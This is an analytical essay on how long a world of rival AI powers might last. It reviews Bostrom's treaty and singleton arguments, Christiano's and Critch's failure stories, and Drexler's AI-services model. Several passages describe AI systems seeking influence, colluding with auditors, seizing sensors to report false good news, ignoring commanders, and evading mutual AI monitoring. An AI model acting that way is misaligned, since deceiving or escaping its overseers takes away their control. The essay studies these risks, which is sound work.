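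Bostrom also makes a looser argument that doesn't depend on superorganisms. He argues that machine intelligence would change so many of the conditions that determine the size of states that the outcome is harder to predict, and that this uncertainty is itself a reason to take a singleton more seriously. The reasoning makes sense if one starts out thinking that world government is very unlikely. But it doesn't indicate how long a multipolar world would last, and Bostrom admits that the changes could lead to fragmentation instead.

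### Unification by treaty

Bostrom uses the phrase "almost immediately" about the treaty route. Superintelligent rivals could gain a great deal by agreeing to avoid wars, settle space in an orderly way and postpone dangerous technologies, including the next generation of AI. A power with limited wants would also prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a contest in which it might get nothing. Human governments often miss such gains, and Bostrom attributes this mainly to the difficulty of checking compliance, punishing violations and deciding who gets what. If advanced AI made all of this much easier, a treaty could follow quickly.

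Checking for violations might not become easier, because machine intelligence would improve both inspection and concealment. A group of digital minds, for example, could design a weapon without leaving much physical trace. Reliable lie detection would help, since inspectors could ask officials whether they knew of any violations. But Bostrom describes how a leader could beat the test by ordering subordinates to cheat and to hide it even from her, then having her memory of the order erased. She could then truthfully deny knowing of any violations.

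His remedy is a standing commitment to test key officials regularly for any intention to break present or future treaties. It works only if it takes effect before anyone has had the chance to give such an order and forget it. That condition may be hard to meet for a treaty made after the transition, because a machine government running at a thousand times human speed would have the equivalent of 2.7 years to plan its deceptions in a single day. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power after AGI among the solutions that are feasible only with advance work. If so, rivals who had not prepared could not count on a quick treaty afterwards.

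Shulman offers a more detailed system of inspection. Each signatory contributes copies of its own loyal minds to joint monitoring teams, which run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. The teams watch and test citizens everywhere for violations, and every member can raise the alarm independently. Their messages are short and public, so nobody can hide a code in them. The teams are also regularly reset to a saved state, which erases any military secrets they have seen and so answers one of Bostrom's worries, that inspectors would spy for their own side. Shulman thinks the system could grow until it united many superorganisms in one global singleton. But it would be difficult to start, because the teams can only inspect computers they know about, and each government has to let the teams in before it has any proof that its rivals have declared all their computers.

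The treaty would also have to be enforced. Often the threat that the other side will withdraw is enough to deter cheating. That threat fails when a party would gain so much by cheating that it would no longer care if the other side withdrew, and a second transition could offer a gain that large. Bostrom suggests an independent agency with enough military strength to enforce the treaty against the signatories, who would design it together so that all could trust it. On page 182 he acknowledges that this agency would in effect be a singleton.

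Daily life might hardly change when a multipolar world ends. In his 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom imagined a superintelligent singleton that people living under it would barely notice, because it only enforced a few background conditions such as security. The multipolar world would still have ended once the agency could overrule the signatories.

The treaty would be hard to sign because the powers would have to create something stronger than themselves, and they could not correct it later if they had made a mistake. Bostrom replies that the designers might be superintelligent and therefore much better at the job than humans. A government that had any doubt about the design might still prefer an ordinary treaty it could leave, and the world would then remain multipolar.

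### Bargains that end quickly or not at all

The remaining obstacle is agreeing on how to divide the gains. Bostrom gives the example of two people who could make a dollar together, but each insists on 60 cents, so they make nothing. Machines may bargain differently because some could commit to a policy they cannot abandon, and prove it by letting others read their source code. The first to do this would have an enormous advantage. If its participation is essential and it commits to refusing anything less than 99 per cent of the gains, the others must accept 1 per cent or get nothing. They could protect themselves by committing to reject unfair offers, but they would have to do so before the first power made its demand.

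Bostrom concludes on page 184 that there is "no clear reason" why such manoeuvres would long delay an agreement, "if an agreement were ever to be reached". Fast minds make this plausible, because thirty years of negotiation at human speed would take 11 days at a thousand times that speed. However, counting missiles and visiting data centres would still take as long as they do now.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on the rivals reaching an agreement. If two powers each bind themselves to take at least 60 per cent before they learn of the other's commitment, no division can satisfy both. Human negotiators in this position eventually back down, but machines with unbreakable commitments can't, so the technology that could settle a dispute in minutes could also make it permanent. Bostrom recognises this danger and mentions total war as a possible result. He hopes that the parties would settle on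 some obvious standard of fairness, but says it is not clear what equilibrium they would reach. His argument therefore implies that a multipolar world would end almost immediately if the rivals agree and last indefinitely if they don't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since claimed that rival superintelligences would strike bargains with one another. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* cites a similar idea from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which the leading American system may merge with its Chinese rival. A merger would end the multipolar world, but a bargain in which two powers divide the solar system and keep their own armies would not. Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that contracts can coordinate agents with different values. If machines are very good at keeping such agreements, they have less need to merge.

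### The long trend and the endless war

Bostrom presents a later singleton as the natural end of an apparent long-term trend towards larger political units. In an endnote on page 289, he estimates that the largest units have grown by seven orders of magnitude, from perhaps a hundred people in a hunter-gatherer tribe to more than a billion in the largest states today. One more order of magnitude would bring everyone into a single unit. Bostrom considers it more appropriate to measure each unit's share of humanity. By that measure, the increase may be as little as two orders of magnitude, because the world's population was much smaller then and a tribe may have included as much as a thousandth of it.

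The trend is weak evidence that a multipolar period would be short. It took thousands of years, and we can't tell from it how long the last step would take. It has also reversed. A century ago the British Empire ruled nearly a quarter of humanity, while India, the most populous state today, has less than a fifth.

Bostrom himself allows an exception, an "interminable conflict" in which no faction wins and no singleton forms. Distance could make such a division permanent. Shulman expects emulations to try to create a singleton if they can, but he thinks this would only be feasible before they disperse into space. If the rivals left the solar system still fighting or arguing, neither a treaty nor a victory on Earth would unite them.

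On Earth, a divided digital world might not last long enough to become permanent. An endnote on page 287 of *Superintelligence* gives another of Shulman's arguments. If a digital economy moves a thousand times faster than humans do, people who hope to live alongside it for another 50 calendar years depend on its political order holding through 50,000 years of internal change. Bostrom adds that even a 0.01 per cent risk of nuclear war or a similar cataclysm in each of those years would make disaster nearly certain. The chance of avoiding it would be 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7 per cent. At the same risk, the chance of a cataclysm would reach 50 per cent within about 6,900 subjective years, or just under seven calendar years.

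Bostrom chose the 0.01 per cent risk as an illustration and had no evidence for it. At a tenth of that risk, the chance of a cataclysm would reach 50 per cent after about 69 years. These figures are not estimates of when one power would take over, because a cataclysm might leave several weakened rivals. He suggests that a more stable digital order would be needed, perhaps a singleton that gradually made itself more secure.

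## What durations do Christiano's and Critch's gradual stories imply?

Bostrom imagines rival superintelligences that might fight, make a treaty or quarrel forever. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch start their stories with ordinary companies and governments that hand more and more of their work to AI. Humans lose control of the world in these stories, and in some they die out, but no single AI takes over.

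Neither Christiano nor Critch says how long the rival systems would coexist. The closest Christiano comes is a guess of 3 to 30 years for the passage from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity, the point at which machines drive change too fast for people to follow. In Critch's fastest story, three automated organisations divide up the Earth a little over a year after the software behind them is released, and they are still separate when the last humans die.

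### Christiano's undated failure

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways AI could lead to disaster. In the first, AI is better at reaching goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them, and a system that tries millions of strategies may well find that the second works better. People correct such problems at first, but as the economy grows more complex, they need AI to make the corrections. That AI also pursues measurable goals, and people gradually lose the ability to steer events.

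The second way is that training may produce systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that brings them more of it. Eventually so much depends on automation that humanity could not recover if many systems failed together, and from then on these systems have more to gain from a breakdown than from cooperation. Christiano expects the break to come during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, when one failure could set off others. It could also be bloodless, if generals give an order and their automated army ignores it.

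The essay gives almost no durations. People overcome the problems "for a while", states that slow down "rapidly" fall behind, and the breakdown comes "eventually". The only unit of time appears in Christiano's remark that he would be scared even with "several years" of AI progress, which describes the run-up. He also writes that by the time humans spread through the stars, their present values will be only one force among many, which suggests a very long decline.

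Christiano told Shulman in the comments that the line about the stars was misleading, because he expected catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before the singularity. He wrote that if there were a Dyson sphere (a shell of machinery that collects a star's energy) in 2050, it's not clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He guessed that robots might take over something like a year after things went wrong.

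That year separates humanity's loss of control from the machines' seizure of force, and the machines might go on competing long afterwards. Richard Ngo, another commenter, questioned whether they would revolt at all, since the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to police the others. Wei Dai replied that a revolt doesn't need a firm pact, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power at around the same time. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult among systems as powerful as today's companies but fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries. Dai's example also suggests that the machines could stay divided after a revolt without a pact, as China stayed divided among its commanders for about twelve years, from 1916 to 1928.

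Shulman could imagine a more lasting division in which AI systems take over the United States and China, Japan keeps control of its own AI and robot army, and both AI-run and human-run states survive from then on. This would require a close balance of power. But he thought half-controlled AI was generally unstable, because people would either use it to build AI they controlled better or lose control completely.

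### Three to thirty years

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano published in 2021, follows a similar failure in more detail and does contain a figure. AI runs factories, warehouses and construction sites, and designs the robots that work in them. Nobody can follow the designs, so people judge the systems by whether investments pay, products sell and cities survive in war games. Some early systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. People respond with more sensors, more audits and penalties for fraud discovered later, and the machines learn to avoid anything a sensor might report. In the end the machines seize the sensors and make them report good news forever, and humans are either dead or powerless.

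Rivalry between states keeps anyone from stopping this. For some time the United States could still shut down its new factories, but it would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same. American defence officials think even a few years' delay might have that effect. Treaties prevent some of the worst abuses, though no human understands how the treaties work.

In his notes on the story, Christiano guesses that the passage from a "kind-of-weird world" to the singularity would take 3 to 30 years, depending largely on where one draws the line for "kind of weird". He sets the story at roughly three years, which feels a bit fast to him. A much slower change would worry him less, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

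The figure has a vague start, and the multipolar world may still exist at its end. When a commenter asked why the AIs all seemed to be on the same team, Christiano replied that they fight all the time, mostly in prosaic ways, as when the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King compete for customers. He added that they don't need to conspire against humans, because many of them do well by their own standards if the sensors show good news. The story therefore implies that rivalry among AI-run firms and states lasts at least about three years, but it sets no maximum.

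The same commenter asked why no war broke out. Christiano answered that he had mostly extended the recent trend, and that the takeoff in his story was subjectively shorter than the seventy years since the last major war. Taken literally, his answer implies that the three calendar years contained fewer than seventy subjective years, an average speed-up of less than about 23 times. If the machines thought much faster than that, seventy years of peace would be a poor guide to whether war would break out during the takeoff.

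### The four-year doubling

AI Impacts records that Christiano had earlier defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. Christiano reasoned that before anyone has AI that can raise growth to 100 per cent, somebody will have AI that can raise it to, say, 50 per cent. He expected the gap between the two to be years, rather than months or decades. In one discussion, he gave a slow takeoff a 70 per cent chance.

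A takeoff that only just passed Christiano's test might be over in five or six years, which Bostrom would call moderate, not slow.

A takeoff can also fail the test when AI improves gradually. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that technology might progress slowly while output grows fast, because AI may add little to the economy until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. A reply to the post gives an example in which AI output is added to human output and triples every year. If human output is fixed at 1, world output first doubles in one year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, just short of a doubling.

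The same sum with other growth rates, if human output stays constant, gives these results:

| AI output grows each year by a factor of | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth of total output over the four years before | Christiano's test | Time since AI output was 1% of human output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.85-fold | Slow | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98-fold | Just fails | 4.2 years |
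| 4 | 0.5 | 1.50-fold | Fast | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.12-fold | Fast | 1.1 years |

In this model, the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is very close to a tripling each year. The last column comes closest to a duration because it shows how long AI would be a visible part of the economy before growth exploded. But it still measures takeoff, not how long rivals coexist.

Power might also change hands before economic growth speeds up. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly dies, so the human part of a multipolar world would end without any fast doubling of output. The doubling test bears on rivalry only indirectly, because if growth takes years to build up, a power a few months behind has time to copy the leader or organise against it.

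### The ten-year window

In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano gives a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. AI takeover accounts for 11 of those 20 points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for the remaining 9. He gives a 46 per cent chance that humanity will have irreversibly spoiled its future within the same ten years, with 22 points for AI takeover, 9 for deaths from other causes and 15 for other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia.

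Christiano puts the chance of disaster within a ten-year period at 20 per cent, but he does not predict that anything will last ten years. The deaths could come at any point in that period. His estimate also fits very different levels of risk over time. If the risk were constant, it would be about 2.2 per cent a year, and the chance of disaster would reach 50 per cent after 31 years. If all the danger lay in the first year, the chance would stay at 20 per cent for ever.

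The probabilities also don't show how many powers are left. One AI or several could carry out a takeover, and the worlds where most people survive might have one government or many.

### The Production Web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells one basic story several times, changing who does what. In the first version, competing firms sell software that can manage a company. Managers use it to automate their own jobs, and companies that refuse fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. "Within a few years",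 software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies.

In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate instead of being replaced by digital currencies, and countries with loose rules attract the web's companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

At the end of all three versions, the companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, until humans can no longer survive.

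The "few years" cover only the replacement of workers. Critch gives no date for when humans can no longer stop the production web, or for when they go extinct. The companies never merge, so the slow versions imply that rival machine-run companies coexist for at least a few years.

The fast version gives dates for its events. In it, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that broker deals and keep part of the profit.

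| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | CoinMart releases the bargaining software |
| Day 30 | Five DAOs are running, and by day 60 there are dozens |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs can deal with human institutions extremely reliably |
| Day 150 | DAOs have business arrangements with almost every major company |
| Within six months | Construction of mines and well-defended factories begins |
| End of month 12 | One DAO's housing project completes 100,000 free houses a day |
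| Start of year two | A DAO brokers nuclear disarmament, with armed drones to encourage some of the leaders |
| Soon afterwards | Three DAOs start to cover the Earth with factories and divide it between them |

Rival DAOs exist by day 30, so they have coexisted for about eleven months when the second year begins. The three largest then build factories that build more factories. One pulls ahead, but to avoid a conflict the three agree to split the Earth and the space above it into three conical sectors. Each fortifies its sector in case of a future war. Humans need some months to realise what is happening, and they die out "eventually". The story therefore implies that rival powers coexist for about eleven months, then some more months, then a period of unknown length, with three powers left at the end. No higher authority can enforce the agreement between the three, so they are not a singleton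 in Bostrom's sense.

The truce in Critch's story is hard to believe. A factory takes around six hours to assemble and gives rise to five more each day until its resources run out, so until then the number of factories multiplies by about six every day. A one-day lead would make the leader six times as large as its rival, and a one-week lead nearly 280,000 times as large. A leader that far ahead would have little reason to bargain. Shortages of material would slow the growth, and the story runs for months rather than the days this growth rate would allow, but Critch doesn't explain what holds the leader back. He takes no position on how fast such a story could really unfold.

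### Extinction without a winner

Critch calls the mechanism a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who performs its steps. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will rejoin the others, so the group still arrives. In the Production Web, the pressure to produce keeps the process on course. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and if regulators close one firm, another can take its customers.

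Companies need land, water and energy to keep up with each other. Once the economy no longer needs people, this demand can leave them without food, even if no company defeats the rest or wants humans gone. That can happen whether one company owns all the factories or a thousand do. Critch thinks several powers might be more likely than a single one to cover the planet with factories, because competition favours organisations that produce quickly.

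Critch describes a similar process in war. Two countries build systems to monitor each other's arsenals, and each promises to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, a machine or a misinformed officer launches the weapons, and the resulting war kills everyone. He calls this a "flash war", and it could end a multipolar world on any day. In a slower variant, each side reluctantly builds more and more robots to hunt the other's citizens until nobody is left.

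One reader, who considered Critch's post among the most important on the subject, still doubted that the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automated companies. These delays could make Critch's "few years" considerably longer.

### Would loyal machines ruin their owners?

Christiano raised a more basic objection in the comments on Critch's post. If each AI were aligned, meaning that it tried to do what its owner wanted, he argued, an automated company would still work at full speed and trade with other automated companies, but it would use the proceeds for its shareholders. He asked why it would ever let them starve. If food and oxygen ran short, the company would work as hard to supply them as to power its factories, and its automated chief executive would explain the danger to the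 board. Christiano concluded that the machines in the story are misaligned, and that the most direct remedy is to align them.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his story, the automated CEO at first checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company, so the board tells the CEO to act alone more often, even after it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board would like the others to stop, but they never reach an agreement. Each step is a sensible response to competition, but together they remove humans from control.

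To Christiano this was still ordinary misalignment. A system that keeps its owner content from day to day, while it moves further and further from what the owner really wants, is exactly what alignment research tries to prevent. He also doubted that firms loyal to humans would lose much ground, and gave an example. If people on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income and he reinvests only 95 per cent, he said, his share of the world will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives an even smaller loss. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, his own wealth grows by a factor of

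10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6,900,

so he keeps about 69 per cent of his original share. The economy has to double more than 13 times for this to happen, which takes 53 years at one doubling every four years and 13 years at one a year. Competition of this kind would squeeze humans out very slowly.

Critch agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values might bring a larger advantage early on. He described a subculture that cares only about power and makes its country more productive, so rival countries eventually have to copy it. Christiano asked why this subculture would be more productive, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for future influence. They did not settle the question.

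The timing of Critch's story depends on how much faster machine-only firms grow than the rest of the economy. Suppose these firms start with a tenth of the economy. If their only advantage is that they reinvest 99 per cent of their income while everyone else reinvests 95 per cent, the rest of the economy has to double about 75 times before the machine-only firms own half of the total. If instead they double every year and the rest doubles every two years, they own half after a little over six years. Critch's story requires something like the second case, and he offered a mechanism for it but no measurement.

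Shulman objected that a few governments could stop the process. When he wrote, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world output above $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These states already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would learn of the danger in time, and there are few enough of them to agree on a slowdown. Humans would then survive in a world that was still multipolar. Shulman acknowledged that this might fail if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before anyone could prevent it.

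In reply, Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on AI safety this century until humans died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single power would take over the world. He therefore thought rivalry was more likely to kill everyone than to produce a single ruler. But the extinction could happen at any time in the almost eighty years left in the century.

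### Industrial dehumanization by 2050

By October 2024 Critch had become far more pessimistic and had put much narrower dates on his forecast. He thought it 80 per cent likely that someone would develop AGI before the end of 2029, and gave humanity about a 15 per cent chance of surviving the arrival of AI. The other 85 per cent has two parts:

| Route to extinction | Probability | When humanity's fate is sealed | When the last humans die |
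|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over one of the first AGIs | 35% | By 2030, for 28 of the 35 points | Before 2040 |
| Industrial dehumanization | 50% | Between 2030 and 2040, for 40 of the 50 points | Between 2040 and 2050 |

Critch's forecast of industrial dehumanization ends the same way as the Production Web. He separates a machine economy of mining, materials, property, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight from a human economy of health care, farming, education, entertainment and care for the environment. In the forecast, the machine economy grows until it can sustain itself, and the human economy withers. The last people die from pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three. Critch gives humanity a 65 per cent chance of surviving the first AGIs, and a 50 per cent chance of surviving them but then dying out through industrial dehumanization. If humanity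 did survive the first AGIs, it would therefore still have about a 77 per cent chance of dying out this way.

If AGI arrives at the end of 2029 and the last humans die between 2040 and 2050, humans live alongside it for roughly 10 to 20 years. The whole process takes at most about 25 years from the date of the forecast. Critch calls it multipolar, and no company or state absorbs the others at any stage. His dates therefore estimate how long humans survive among the rivals, without setting a limit on how long the rivals last.

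In the forecast, Critch also answers Christiano's question about loyal machines. He now argues that some owners would accept the end of humanity. He calls this attitude "successionism" and attributes it to motives including selfishness, short-term thinking, hatred of humanity and a belief that AIs are our children. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate a dehumanised economy because it makes them more powerful until it kills them too. Obedient AI would not protect humanity, because it would obey these people too.

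Successionism explains why an aligned company might work against humanity. Critch estimates that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, are willing to see humans die out for the sake of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than a survey. Successionism doesn't explain how such a small minority could prevail by the 2040s. They would have to grow much faster than everyone else, or persuade governments not to interfere. Critch's remedy is a worldwide agreement to protect industries that serve people, and he has co-founded a health-care company for this reason. If the remedy worked, the rivals could go on competing and humans would no longer face a deadline.

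*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to politics and culture as well as the economy. Companies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need disappears, and votes and consumer choices lose their force. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others, because wealth buys political influence and politics shapes the economy.

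Here "gradual" contrasts with the sudden takeover in other stories and does not specify a number of years. The mechanism could work over five years or fifty, so it does not particularly support Critch's dates. As in his story, no AI has to win. Competing companies and states each gain by replacing people, and the pressure to do so lasts as long as the competition. A world authority strong enough to end the competition could remove that pressure, but people would have to create that authority while they still had some influence over their governments.

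## Would Drexler's economy of AI services last?

Critch's machine companies escape human control because each runs a whole business by itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, describes an economy with just as much automation, in which people buy AI services for individual jobs and remain in charge. He calls this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Together the services could do anything a superintelligence could do, with no single agent at the centre.

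Drexler doesn't say how many years the arrangement would last. He makes no assumption about how fast or in what order AI research would be automated, and he gives no dates where he discusses agents, world security or the concentration of power. But he argues that services would come before general-purpose agents, and that people would then have little need to replace the services with agents.

### A service that builds services

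Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system carries out for a client, either a person or another program. Complex services call on simpler ones. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, route planning and speech, and none of them needs the others' abilities.

The collection becomes general because it can develop new services. Drexler reasons that AI will gradually automate every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Each improvement in the research tools speeds up the next. Progress could become extremely fast without any program rewriting itself, because the improvement happens across a whole research community, as it does today.

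In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means what "general" means in AGI. He avoided the term "AGI" because people usually use it to mean a single agent that has every ability, improves itself and pursues broad goals in the world. His economy also has agents, but they are products of the services. For example, a service might design a delivery robot, which would do its job without redesigning itself.

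### Why people might keep buying services

Drexler's main reason is that AGI agents would have nothing extra to sell. Customers want a car driven, a theorem proved or a patient cared for, and a pool of services that can extend itself will eventually supply all of these. Drexler says anyone who expects more from an AGI agent has either misunderstood CAIS or rejects it, perhaps as unfeasible. This makes the claim nearly true by definition. But a comprehensive range of services would include building an AGI agent, so the first one could appear soon after somebody ordered it. Drexler accepts this, and thinks people will probably build AGI "unless actively prevented", because so many want to.

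Drexler expects AGI agents to arrive late, in a world that already has superintelligent advice and security systems, where superintelligence alone would give a newcomer no special advantage. On his account, the period with services and no AGI agents might therefore be quite short, but services could remain stronger than any agent for a very long time.

Drexler also argues that nearly all practical jobs have a natural end. A translation system is finished once it has translated the sentence, and it gains nothing by acquiring money or avoiding being switched off. Making such a system better at its job tends to make it narrower, because abilities it doesn't need use computing time. Drexler compares this to vehicle design, where no single vehicle can both carry a busload of passengers and set a speed record. He treats even developing a cure for cancer as many smaller jobs, such as modelling cells,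 running experiments and reviewing proposals, with people deciding what to fund.

But some customers will want jobs that have no end. Drexler imagines a system with internet access, instructed to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid to bring the price down. He says such systems present particularly difficult problems. A few customers who wanted them could end the services period, even if everyone else was content with AI translators and aircraft designers.

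Another reason is that services can check one another. One system proposes a plan, several others look for faults, and a single honest critic can expose a deception. Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder as the systems grow more numerous and more different from one another. It also helps if each copy starts every question with no memory of earlier ones, since a conspiracy then can't build up over time. Suppose ten critics each have an even chance of going along with a deception. The chance that all ten do so is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, if they decide independently, but one in two if they are copies of the same system and always decide alike.

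Finally, Drexler expects people to keep the most important decisions. Machines will take over missile defence and financial trading, which reward speed, but strategy develops more slowly. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose among them by instinct. But a leader who chooses within seconds between plans she doesn't understand has kept little more than the formal power to approve them, like the company boards in Critch's story.

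### One owner or many

How long services last and how long rivalry lasts are separate questions, since AI could change its form without changing hands, or change hands without changing its form:

| | Bounded services do the work | General agents do the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Several owners** | Drexler's economy, if it grows out of today's competing laboratories | Rival powers, each run by its own agent |
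| **One owner** | A state whose services outclass everyone else's | A single superintelligence in control |

If one state gained control of all the important AI services, the multipolar world would end, even though services such as translation and aircraft design kept working as before. If each of five rival states replaced its services with a general agent, the services period would end, but there would still be five powers.

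Most of Drexler's reasons concern the form AI takes, not who owns it. Systems can check one another even when one government owns them all, and a dictator can order bounded tasks. His argument about owners is that many independent groups develop AI today and that automation doesn't force them to merge. He finds it hard to imagine any one system with more ability than the rest of the world's AI combined. But he also says that fast progress, driven by tools the leader keeps to itself, could open wide gaps between competing groups. An early lead in automated research might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. His model is compatible with either several competing owners or one dominant owner, so it does not predict how long several owners would last.

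One advantage Drexler claims for AI services could work against the smaller owners. He points out that self-driving cars learn as a fleet. The manufacturer collects experience from every vehicle, uses it to train better software and sends that software back to all of them, so a fleet of *N* cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need. To collect 100 million hours of driving, a firm with 100,000 cars needs 1,000 hours from each, and a firm with a million cars needs 100. The larger firm gathers experience ten times as fast and may attract more customers as a result, though extra driving probably improves the software less and less as fewer rare cases remain to be learned.

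Drexler's plan for protecting the world from hostile agents might itself leave one power in charge. He proposes impartial security services, designed through superintelligent war games, that could use ample resources and effective surveillance to block an attack whatever the attacker wanted. If these services could stop any state, and no state could stop them, they would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, like the enforcement agency in his treaty. Drexler doesn't settle who would control them or how far different legal systems could coexist under them. If each bloc ran its own defences instead, the world would stay multipolar.

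### Do tools want to become agents?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* defines a tool AI as one limited to computation, such as classifying or predicting, while humans approve and execute every action. Gwern expects tool AIs to be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trying actions and receiving a score. Agents can also learn how to learn. If he is right, firms that require human approval for every step will fall behind, and the period of pure tools will end once someone sells a good agent.

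Gwern's argument is a strong one against a world of AIs that only give advice, but Drexler's services also drive cars and run laboratories, and he expects reinforcement learning to train many of them. He also separates learning from acting. For example, a manufacturer's training system improves the driving software, while each released version can stay fixed on the road. Gwern's argument would count more directly against Drexler's economy if agents that learned continually from their own work did much better than agents that waited for the next update. Competition would then favour the open-ended, changing systems that Drexler thinks people can do without.

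*Tools want to become agents* makes a different argument, which applies even to a system that only writes plans. Suppose someone asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which is clever and might be able to improve itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. The AI critics in Drexler's proposal could examine the plan before anyone adopted it, and an honest one would point out the danger. But the customer might adopt it anyway, especially if it were a company under pressure from rivals. The services period would then last only as long as such customers could be refused or stopped.

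### How long before the agents arrive?

In a 2019 summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah presents Drexler's main idea as a change of method, in which people look at how AI actually develops instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will appear at some point. On Shah's reading, the services surpass human ability before any single agent does, but he doesn't specify how long before.

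The period of AI services could be short because the services themselves speed up AI research. Suppose that when the services become comprehensive, building a competitive general agent would still take ten years of research at today's pace. If automated research is ten times as fast, the agent arrives in a year; if it is a thousand times as fast, in under four days. Drexler says automated development could accelerate with no obvious limit, so by his account the gap could be tiny. The period would last long only if something held agents back even after they were easy to build, such as a lack of demand, a ban or strong defences.

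In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo says he is sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions. He broadly agrees that AI services will become superhuman in many ways before anyone builds a single superhuman AI, but he thinks Drexler underestimates how far the services will converge into something like one goal-directed agent. He also thinks Drexler's model may poorly describe the period when AI becomes really dangerous. If so, the services economy is a preliminary stage. It might not end on any particular date, because each new connection between services would look like an ordinary improvement.

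Drexler replies that a group of agents isn't automatically one agent. Customers can choose between competing services, which would be impossible with a single mind. Game theory also shows that rational agents with different goals can fail to reach an outcome that would suit them all better. This is a good answer to the claim that services *must* merge, but their owners might still join them up for convenience, and Drexler wants more research on whether linked services could start to behave like an agent. The merging could also stop at the boundaries between owners, so that six rival owners of services ended up with six rival agents.

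### One model for many jobs

The clearest change since 2019 is the rise of foundation models, large systems that a developer trains once on broad data and then uses for many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* describes Drexler's work as giving the impression, at the time, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Its author still agreed with much of Drexler's model more than four years later, but thought that it had missed something crucial about services and specialisation by neglecting foundation models.

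Drexler himself gave an example of one system doing the work of several. Google had trained a single translation system on 12 language pairs with no more parameters, or adjustable numbers, than a system for one pair, and its performance came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair systems. Yet he doubted that training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would bring a compelling advantage. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* concluded that the trend was towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, and pointed out that GPT-4 was already more unified than a reader of Drexler would have expected.

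But a shared model can still provide separate services. One copy can translate a contract while another checks a bridge design, and neither needs information about the other or the same goal. Drexler expected developers to run the same architecture many times for different uses. The similarity between copies is a bigger problem for him, because his protection against collusion depends on diversity. Ten critics built on one model are closer to the case where the chance of a shared deception stays at one in two. Owners could buy critics from a competitor, but the safety of the services would then depend on there being several owners.

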